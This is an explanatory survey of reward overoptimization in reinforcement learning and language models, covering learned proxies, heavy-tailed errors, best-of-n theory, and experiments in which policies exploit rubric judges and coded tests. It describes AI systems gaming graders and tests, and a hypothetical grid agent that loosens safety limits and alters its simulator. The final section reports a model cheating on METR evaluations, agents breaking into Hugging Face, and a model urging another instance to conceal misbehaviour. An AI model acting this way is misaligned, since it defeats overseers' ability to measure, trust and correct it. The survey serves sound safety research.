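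Training on binary choices between short clips helps explain the loopholes. A 10-point clip loses to an 11-point clip just as it loses to a 100-point clip, so the reward model can learn the size of a reward only indirectly. In games where points are rare, many pairs of clips contain no points, and the model learns little from them. The learned rewards also matched the score less well over short stretches of play than over long ones, and an agent can exploit a slightly mistimed reward by triggering it repeatedly.

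Reward hacking persisted only when the reward model was frozen. With continued feedback, performance sometimes dropped temporarily, but once the bad behaviour became common, it appeared in the clips and the annotator could mark it down. The agents got new feedback every 100,000 steps, or 500 times in a full run, while the language-model experiment by Wolf and colleagues had four rounds. A single round of RLHF usually keeps its reward model fixed, so it is closer to the frozen condition than to the one with continued feedback.

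New labels did not help when annotators were aiming for something other than the game's score. In Pong and Breakout, human annotators favoured hitting the ball over scoring points. The agents sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators punished deaths, which do not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

The frozen-model test also reveals a weakness in ordinary evaluations. A policy trained alongside a reward model may do well even if the model is accurate only for the behaviour that policy went through. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found other learned rewards that failed when used to train a new policy from scratch, both in small tabular problems and in continuous control tasks. The severity of the failure depended on the reward model's design and the behaviour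 in its training data.

### Why language models have looked smoother

Whether the proxy is hand-written or learned explains little about whether the decline is sudden or gradual. The hand-written glucose reward produced a gradual decline, and the learned Atari rewards produced severe collapses. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran an RLHF experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 70-million-parameter learned proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Gold reward was 16.4 for the initial policy and fell to 9.2 without a penalty. With two intermediate KL penalties, the median gold rewards were 14.2 and 12.7. Since each median comes from five runs, at least one run in each group ended partway between success and failure.

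One run in that experiment also failed with little effect on its gold score. At the best KL penalty, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model used as a second judge, preferred the trained policy's answers to the initial policy's about half the time in the median run but only 12% of the time in the worst. The five runs' gold scores at that penalty had a standard deviation of just 0.27, so no run can have scored far below the others. Gold reward can therefore follow a smooth curve even when a single run collapses or the policy fails on individual prompts.

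The horizontal axis matters more. Pan and colleagues trained a separate policy for each network size, and a larger network may find a strategy that a smaller one never could. Most language-model curves instead show a policy of fixed size as its KL divergence grows, and Gao and colleagues found almost the same turning point for the two policy sizes they compared. Even the same change can look sudden on one axis and gradual on another. In the example of the one-in-a-million strategy, halving β moves the policy from 0.2 nats to 13.8. Plotted against KL divergence, the strategy's share of attempts rises almost in a straight line, reaching half at about 6 nats.

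In simulators, the KL divergence between actions can also understate how much a policy's effects have changed. A glucose policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions, but over thousands of steps the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on actions alone cannot guarantee an improvement in such tasks. A chatbot that answers a single prompt has no later situations to drift into, so a penalty on its answers does not have this weakness. This difference between simulators and chatbots may shrink as developers train language models on long tasks with tools.

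The remaining difference is the kind of change that earns the extra reward. Overoptimized summaries become longer, copy more text and include more pleas for advice, and each of these changes can happen gradually. A language model trained against an automatic check may instead have a single exploit that earns full reward, much like the blocked ramp. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained language models on a task with such a loophole, and true reward levelled off or dropped when the models began cheating.

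## Proofs of total failure and the search for heavy tails

In theory, strong optimization against a flawed proxy can leave a harmless gap between the proxy and the true objective, cancel all the improvement, or be catastrophic. For a language model, the outcome depends mainly on how the proxy's errors are distributed.

### Independent noise

Gao and colleagues modeled the proxy score of an answer as X + Z, where X is the answer's true value and Z is an error unrelated to it, both normally distributed. They used this model to calculate how much true value a high score implies.

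The covariance between X and the score is Var(X), because Z is independent of X, and the variance of the score is Var(X) + Var(Z). The best straight-line prediction of X from the score therefore has the slope

c = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The part of X that this line doesn't predict has no correlation with the score. For normal variables, no correlation means independence, so that part has the same average at every score. This gives

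expected true gain = c × proxy gain

where both gains are relative to a random answer. With equal variances, as in Yudkowsky's example with normal noise, half of the proxy gain is real. If the error has twice the standard deviation of the true value, only a fifth is.

Since c is positive, a higher score always implies a higher expected true value. Gao and colleagues proved that nearly the same formula holds for small, bounded errors. Such noise widens the gap between proxy and true value but can't cause the downturn they measured.

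Noise also reduces the gain in true value less than one might expect from the formula. At 8 nats, optimizing a perfect proxy can raise true value by up to 4 standard deviations. If the proxy's error varies as much as true value does, the best policy for the proxy raises the proxy by 5.7 and true value by 2.8, so the noise removes 29% of the attainable improvement.

### What a very high score implies

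Noise does more damage when extreme errors are common. Suppose that half of all answers are correct and worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and each answer's score is its worth plus an error that is independent of correctness. An answer that scores 10 is either correct with an error of 9 or incorrect with an error of 10. If the errors follow a standard normal distribution, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9, so the answer is almost certainly correct. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails, an error of 10 is two thirds as common as an error of 9, so the score gives little information about whether the answer is correct.

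The table shows the chance that an answer with a given score is correct. The Laplace distribution lies between the other two, with tails that shrink exponentially.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 73% | 51% |

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that the pattern holds generally when true value has upper and lower limits and the errors are independent of it. As n grows, the true value obtained by best-of-n sampling approaches the maximum possible under normal errors, levels off above the average under Laplace errors, and eventually returns to the average of a single random draw under heavy-tailed errors.

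The return can be too slow to observe. In the simulations, which went up to n = 512, true value always declined when the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at the end, although the theorem guarantees that it will eventually fall.

### High reward at almost no KL cost

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a KL penalty protects against heavy-tailed errors. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows. They proved that if a proxy's scores have such a tail, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence.

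One can construct such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability of scoring above it to c/t, where c is a constant. These answers score at least t, so they add at least about c to the average. A higher threshold gives the same gain while changing fewer answers. The KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which it grew, and if the scores are heavy-tailed, this product shrinks towards zero as t rises.

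For example, suppose the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. Each row below raises the average proxy reward by about 15.

| Threshold t | Initial chance of exceeding it | New chance | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10^9 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10^15 | 0.01% | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10^21 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 |

If the initial chance were e^(−t) instead, the same new chances would raise the average by about 10 and require a KL divergence of about 10 nats at every threshold.

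True value hardly changes, because the policy in the last row alters only one answer in a million. Kwa and colleagues proved that if true value is light-tailed, its average returns to the starting level as the KL divergence approaches zero.

"Catastrophic" here means that the optimized policy is no better than the base model despite its enormous proxy reward, not that it does harm. Someone using the policy in the last row would almost never notice a difference from the base model. The theorem describes a complete loss of the expected gain, which is much milder than the severe losses Yudkowsky predicted.

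The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, proxy reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together, so true value could also rise. They think failure is more likely when developers adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once a policy gets most of its reward from rare, extreme scores, it can give up quality elsewhere and use the divergence this saves to make those scores more extreme.

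### Why light-tailed errors are safer

If the error Z is light-tailed and independent of the true value X, a weaker KL penalty leads to more true value. The best policy under a penalty of weight β multiplies the probability of each answer by e^((X + Z)/β), which equals e^(X/β) times e^(Z/β). Because X and Z are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of X. The policy therefore reaches the same true value as it would by optimizing X directly with the same β. The errors only increase the KL divergence.

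As β approaches zero, true value approaches its maximum, or grows without limit if it has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues state the second case as a theorem. The argument assumes that a best policy exists. With an exponential error tail, e^(−t/b), one exists only when β is larger than b.

Best-of-n sampling cannot exploit a heavy tail as easily, because it can make an answer at most n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for tails that shrink like e^(−x^θ), the best-of-n reward grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). The paper concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. But this bound limits only the proxy reward, and true value can still fall back to its starting level.

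Kwa and colleagues saw true value fall back in this way in simulations with n up to 65,536. The true values had a standard deviation of 2, and most of the error distributions had a standard deviation of 1. True value kept rising when the errors were normal. With heavy-tailed errors, it usually peaked at an n between 100 and 1,000 and then declined. It never rose significantly above zero when the errors came from the Lévy distribution, whose variance is infinite.

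They also used PPO to train a policy with 1 billion parameters on a deliberately flawed reward. They treated a reward model's score as the true value and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Halfway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the word filled the answers, and the proxy reward passed 10^9. A target for the KL divergence did not prevent this, although capping each reward would have.

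### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens generated by Meta's Llama 2 7B-chat.

The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the generated texts both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. Their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier might indicate a truly heavy tail, but the scores were also consistent with a light one. The generated texts are better evidence because RLHF doesn't start from a model that produces random tokens.

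Random sampling cannot detect high scores that occur much less often than once in 16,000 texts. Kwa and colleagues therefore ran an adversarial search, which repeatedly changed tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.2377, compared with a base reward of 0.3329, but the logarithm of its probability under the Llama model was −1,339.7. A policy that behaved like Llama 99% of the time and produced this sequence the other 1% would have

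KL ≈ 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats

reward gain ≈ 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.019

The paper reports a gain of 0.0257, which comes from adding the two rewards instead of subtracting them, so one of the signs is probably a mistake. The gain is tiny either way. If scores are normally distributed, the best policy at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats gains about 5.2 standard deviations. The search found nothing close to the extreme scores at low KL divergence that the theorem requires.

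This evidence is reassuring but limited. It covers two fairly small reward models, and a stronger search might find higher scores. It also concerns the proxy score rather than the error, though Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because heavy tails in true value and error would rarely cancel out.

### Errors that depend on quality

If errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, the downturn that Gao and colleagues measured should not have happened. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were probably not independent, but they also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

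Their own example shows that selecting for higher scores can lower the average true value, even with light-tailed errors, if the errors are not independent of true value. True value has a standard normal distribution. Answers with a true value between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get no error, so the errors average zero at every level of true value. The average true value is 0.74 among answers that score at least 1, but only 0.32 among those that score at least 4, most of which are mediocre answers with large positive errors.

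The paper gives zero as the limit of average true value as scores rise. The average eventually climbs back towards 1, because the best of the noisy answers need the least luck to reach a given score. The example still supports the paper's point, since true value falls along the way and stays modest at the highest scores.

Gui and colleagues proved a more general result about normal errors whose size depends on true value. At extreme scores, nearly all answers have whichever true value comes with the largest errors. If the worst answers have the largest errors, best-of-n eventually selects the worst answers, which is worse than the catastrophe Kwa and colleagues described. In one simulation, true value fell by 1.9 standard deviations between its peak and n = 512, ending below the value from random selection. Ordinary accuracy gives little protection against this, since one proxy that failed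 could still rank 83% of pairs correctly.

A simpler version applies to problems with right and wrong answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. The highest of n normal scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), where μ is their mean and σ their standard deviation. If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones vary more, the incorrect ones catch up at about

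n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. It rises to about 3,000 if the standard deviations differ by only 0.25. Far beyond n*, accuracy falls towards zero even though both sets of scores are normally distributed.

### Newer measurements

Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in a public collection of answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. They scored the answers with six recent reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. As n grew, best-of-n accuracy often rose slowly or levelled off, and in some settings it fell.

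Gui and colleagues checked the top of the score range directly, using public data for 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs with Starling-7B lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points compared with picking one at random. Accuracy also fell by 7.6 points with the much larger Nemotron-340B.

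The Starling result shows a weakness in looking for heavy tails in the scores alone. Starling appears to be the same reward model that Kwa and colleagues had found to be probably light-tailed. Its scores can look normally distributed while the programs it scores highest are wrong. Gui and colleagues tested which measures could predict where a limit on n would help across all 65 combinations. The spread of the highest scores did worse than guessing. The share of correct answers among the highest-scoring answers was an excellent predictor, and ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well.

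These data stop at 32 draws, which is only 2.5 nats of optimization. In a separate test on mathematics problems, Gui and colleagues went up to 256 draws, or 4.5 nats, and found no statistically supported decline with any of four reward models when those models were given both the question and the answer. Reinforcement learning often optimizes much further, and a flaw that affects only the top thousandth of answers has little effect on best-of-n until n is close to 1,000.

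### How much information a safe proxy needs

All these results concern the quality of a single answer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy (March 2026), instead considers an agent that acts on the world. A designer gives the agent a fixed proxy reward that depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

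They define a catastrophe as a result below a chosen safety threshold that lies between two baselines. The first baseline is the best result from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes, and any catastrophe is worse than this. A robot following such a policy would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. The second is the best result from fully optimizing a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. They expect this to be far worse, because a highly capable robot might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

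The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's true preferences that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ D / p

An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments, and p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. D is a KL divergence, in bits, that grows as the safety threshold rises further above what blind optimization achieves. If the threshold is 0.5 and blind optimization achieves close to zero (0.001 in the formula), D is about 4 bits. If p is also at most one in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 4 million bits.

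The division by p accounts for the designer having to plan for different sets of attainable outcomes. Suppose the outcomes fall into a million groups and only one group will turn out to be attainable, but the designer doesn't know which. The agent will pursue the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group, so the designer needs the highest-scoring outcomes to be safe across the million groups, which requires about 4 bits per group.

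Catastrophe is therefore most likely when few outcomes are safe, no particular outcome is easy to guarantee, and the agent is capable enough to find the proxy's maximum. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could forbid both, but there may be too many other ways to exploit the proxy to list them all.

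### Capability and the theorem's assumptions

Capability makes the agent dangerous in this model, because an agent that knows nothing about its environment is safe even with a bad proxy. Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, even a few bits of information allow a proxy that improves on them, provided a KL penalty limits the optimization by the right amount. This matches the rise and fall in the reward-model experiments, but the theorem doesn't specify how much to limit optimization or the shape of the decline beyond that point.

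Current reward-model experiments meet some of the theorem's assumptions. Within one round of RLHF, the proxy is usually fixed and scores only the finished text. An untrained policy that produces random text is useless but harmless, as in the theorem's model. But the experiments do not include an agent that understands its environment completely and finds the proxy's true maximum.

The assumption that p is small also fits a chatbot poorly. For a single prompt, a language model can produce any text within its length limit, so p is 1 and the bound falls to about 4 bits in the example above. With a million equally likely prompts, the bound would again be 4 million bits, but only if a good answer to one prompt gave no information about good answers to the others.

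The theorem's least realistic assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are unrelated. Reward models do generalize, as their accuracy on new comparisons shows. A comparison provides at most one bit, so the 64,832 comparisons in the 2020 summarization project could not supply 4 million bits. But a reward model also starts from a language model whose training text contains much information about what people want.

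Marklund and colleagues address generalization with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. Here p is the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. They argue that this chance is just as small, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. The argument is weaker for broad groups. If one group contained every outcome in which the grid keeps running safely, a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them, and a few bits might be enough. The danger therefore depends on whether a proxy can pick out a group that broad without including outcomes that only look safe.

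The theorem does not cover a proxy that developers keep updating, and Marklund and colleagues suggest continued learning from people as a possible remedy. It also does not cover the usual practice of stopping training early and deploying a fixed model, which does not explicitly maximize any reward. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when such a model is safe to future work.

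## Capable models that exploit their graders

Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might not hold once policies could manipulate their graders, a case known as adversarial Goodhart. Since then, many developers have replaced the reward model with a language model that judges each answer against a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria). This judge is also a learned grader, so training against it is a direct test of the predictions about learned proxies. Other experiments use coded tests, which are programs that check an answer. These experiments show how fast an exploit can spread, but provide little evidence about the errors of learned graders. Most experiments of both kinds train policies with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which can exploit a grader without understanding it.

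### Slow declines under rubric judges

Some of the new curves look much like those of 2022. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and science questions. GPT-4o mini marked whether an answer met each criterion in a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 steps (policy updates), GPT-4o mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded answers to a separate set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a stronger model from Anthropic that costs about 20 times as much.

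With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the medical gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The science gold score fell much further, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600, but still by only about one point between successive measurements.

The team repeated the runs with smaller policies. The table gives each policy's best gold score and its average over steps 400 to 600.

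| Policy parameters | Medical: peak | Medical: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |

The mid-sized policy lost the most in both subjects, so these runs do not show that larger policies do worse. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step reduced the largest policy's decline in science from 21.5 points to 16.4. A gold judge that was uniformly too strict would lower the whole curve without changing its shape, but the judge's errors could change as the policy's writing changes, and no people rated the answers.

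A better training judge can prevent this kind of decline. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared GPT-4o mini with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, using a 7-billion-parameter policy. Under the weaker judge, the policy's score on HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A panel of three frontier models rejected 39% of newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% later. Under the stronger judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training.

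Using a stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubric, however. The panel preferred the trained policy's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the initial policy's answers on 78.4% when it did not. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate, and a gold judge applying the same rubric would have missed this decline. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only about 9% rewarded correctness or leaving something out. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's prediction that optimization sacrifices whatever the proxy omits.

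### A flat stretch and then a surge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put a known flaw into the grader to measure when exploitation began. One judge scored each answer, and a second added a bonus if the answer had a chosen superficial feature, so the team could track the score without the bonus throughout training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy in eight combinations of task and feature. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six, starting between steps 68 and 478.

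The researchers defined the onset as the step at which the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had each crossed a threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds. In four of the six runs, the 12 resulting onsets spanned 4 to 14 steps. In the other two, they spanned 46 and 142 steps. The researchers call the emergence gradual rather than abrupt, which describes the slowest run better than the fastest. In five runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset.

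Exploiting a bonus did moderate damage to performance. The initial policy scored 31.7% on a separate test of instruction following. Training without a bonus raised this to 33.3%, while the three runs that exploited a bonus ended between 23.7% and 27.3%. On the medical task, one of the three exploiting runs also finished below the initial policy.

Onset generally came later when the feature seldom appeared in good answers. During the first 60 steps of the two runs with the latest onset, the odds of having the feature were a little over half as high for successful answers as for unsuccessful ones. In the two runs with the earliest onset, the odds were nearly equal. Training may make a feature more common by reinforcing good answers that contain it, well before the policy depends on the bonus.

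*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a sharper divergence between the training reward and an independent measure in a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on mathematics problems. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model rechecked those the program rejected. For the independent measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. The training reward agreed closely with GPT-4o's grades for about 450 iterations. Then the reward surged, GPT-4o's grades dropped steeply towards the end, and training collapsed.

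The researchers had fine-tuned the exploited grader to check answers, which raised its precision on a fixed test set from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. Training against the same model without that fine-tuning produced no such sudden failure. A different grader, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout. Whether failure is sudden can therefore depend on the grader, even with the same policy and task.

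### Why an exploit spreads quickly

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy has already sampled, so an exploit has no effect on training until the policy samples it and receives a reward. Each update then makes the exploit more common, which produces more rewarded examples for the next update.

Suppose an exploit starts in 1 of every 10,000 answers and each update doubles its odds. Suppose also that honest answers are correct 60% of the time and answers that use the exploit are never correct.

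| Updates | Share of answers using the exploit | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 9% | 54% |
| 13 | 45% | 33% |
| 16 | 87% | 8% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.6% |

The true score fell by 6 points over the first ten updates and by 46 over the next six. Someone measuring every 20 steps would see it at 60% at one checkpoint and less than 1% at the next. The KL divergence would give little warning. If nothing else about the policy changes, the whole switch takes about 9 nats, slightly less than the 10 or so that OpenAI had found usually safe.

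The example overstates the speed of the early stage. If the policy samples 256 answers per update, an exploit that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 answers appears about once every 39 updates, and the updates in between cannot reinforce it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how long this stage lasts. They trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 300 steps, with 256 answers per step and a language model as the only grader. They looked for 14 known kinds of exploit. The original policy produced any of them in just 19 of 174,760 answers, or about 1 in 9,200, and no exploit took hold in three control runs. For the other 33 runs, the team first fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 examples, about a quarter of which were exploits. They then calculated each exploit's exposure, the number of rewarded examples to expect per step:

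exposure = N · p · f

Here N is the number of answers per step, p is the chance that the policy produces the exploit, and f is the chance that the judge accepts it. An exploit that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge accepts half the time has an exposure of about 5.

Exploitation took hold in 12 of these 33 runs. The exploit with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12, while the exploit that the judge accepted most often was first in only six. Exploitation took hold after 234 to 804 rewarded examples, at a step roughly inversely proportional to the exposure.

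In the toy example of steady doubling, halving the exploit's initial frequency delays its takeover by one update, but in the experiment, halving the exposure roughly doubled the wait. A simple explanation is that each rewarded example, rather than each update, multiplies the exploit's odds by some factor. Growth would then be very slow while the exploit is rare and speed up as it spreads. An exploit with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 that always fools the judge has an exposure of 0.026. Collecting 234 rewards at that initial rate would take about 9,000 steps, so a run could look healthy for a long time before a fast takeover. The experiment did not test runs close to this length.

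Difficult problems made exploitation more likely. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, an exploit took hold on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with others to the same prompt. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q, an accepted answer gets a weight of

√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) )

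This is about 1.9 when q is 20% and 0.7 when q is 65%, so each accepted exploit moves the policy further when honest answers rarely succeed.

In six further runs, exploits made up only 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training, and those based on exposure were correct about both the first exploit and the range of steps in which it would take hold. Like the forecasts by Deng and colleagues, this method works only for exploits that someone has already listed.

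### Exploits of coded tests

Models can also learn quickly to exploit coded tests. In *Countdown-Code*, the policy earned its reward by passing tests on arithmetic puzzles, while a separate hidden check recorded whether it had solved them. Only two of eight models learned to exploit the tests through reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, keeping every solution that passed the tests, as is common practice. About 1.2% of these passed without solving the puzzle. Most of the fine-tuned models began exploiting the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and in two of them the rate of exploitation peaked at 80–90%. Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on the same examples, but its rate stayed near zero.

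With the number of fine-tuning examples fixed at 2,000, a larger share of cheats led to an earlier onset, as the exposure formula would predict. *Countdown-Code* also notes that other groups, including Anthropic in a November 2025 study, have documented the same kind of exploit in the training of commercial models.

Attempts to exploit a grader can also fade and then return. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small models trained on programming problems tried and failed to exploit the tests in about the first 10 steps. They went back to honest solutions until about step 25, then found an exploit that worked, and it dominated the rest of training. Both models went through these three phases with all five random seeds. A developer who watched only the first 25 steps might have concluded that the problem had gone away.

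### When the yardstick is exploited too

Larger models can also exploit the tests that researchers use to measure them. In June 2026, the AI evaluation organization METR published its attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, so the measured time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

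| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. They still weaken an assumption behind overoptimization curves, that a measurement kept out of training remains a sound guide to true quality, because the result varied at least 24-fold depending on how cheating was treated. The figures are not points on such a curve, since METR tested a finished model and did not train it on these tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. That incident was far more severe, but no curve of proxy against true score exists for it.

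GPT-5.6 Sol is closer than the small policies to the models Gao and colleagues had in mind. METR observed it reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which it tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that such behaviour was open enough to detect. It would worry more about a future model that showed much less of this behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.
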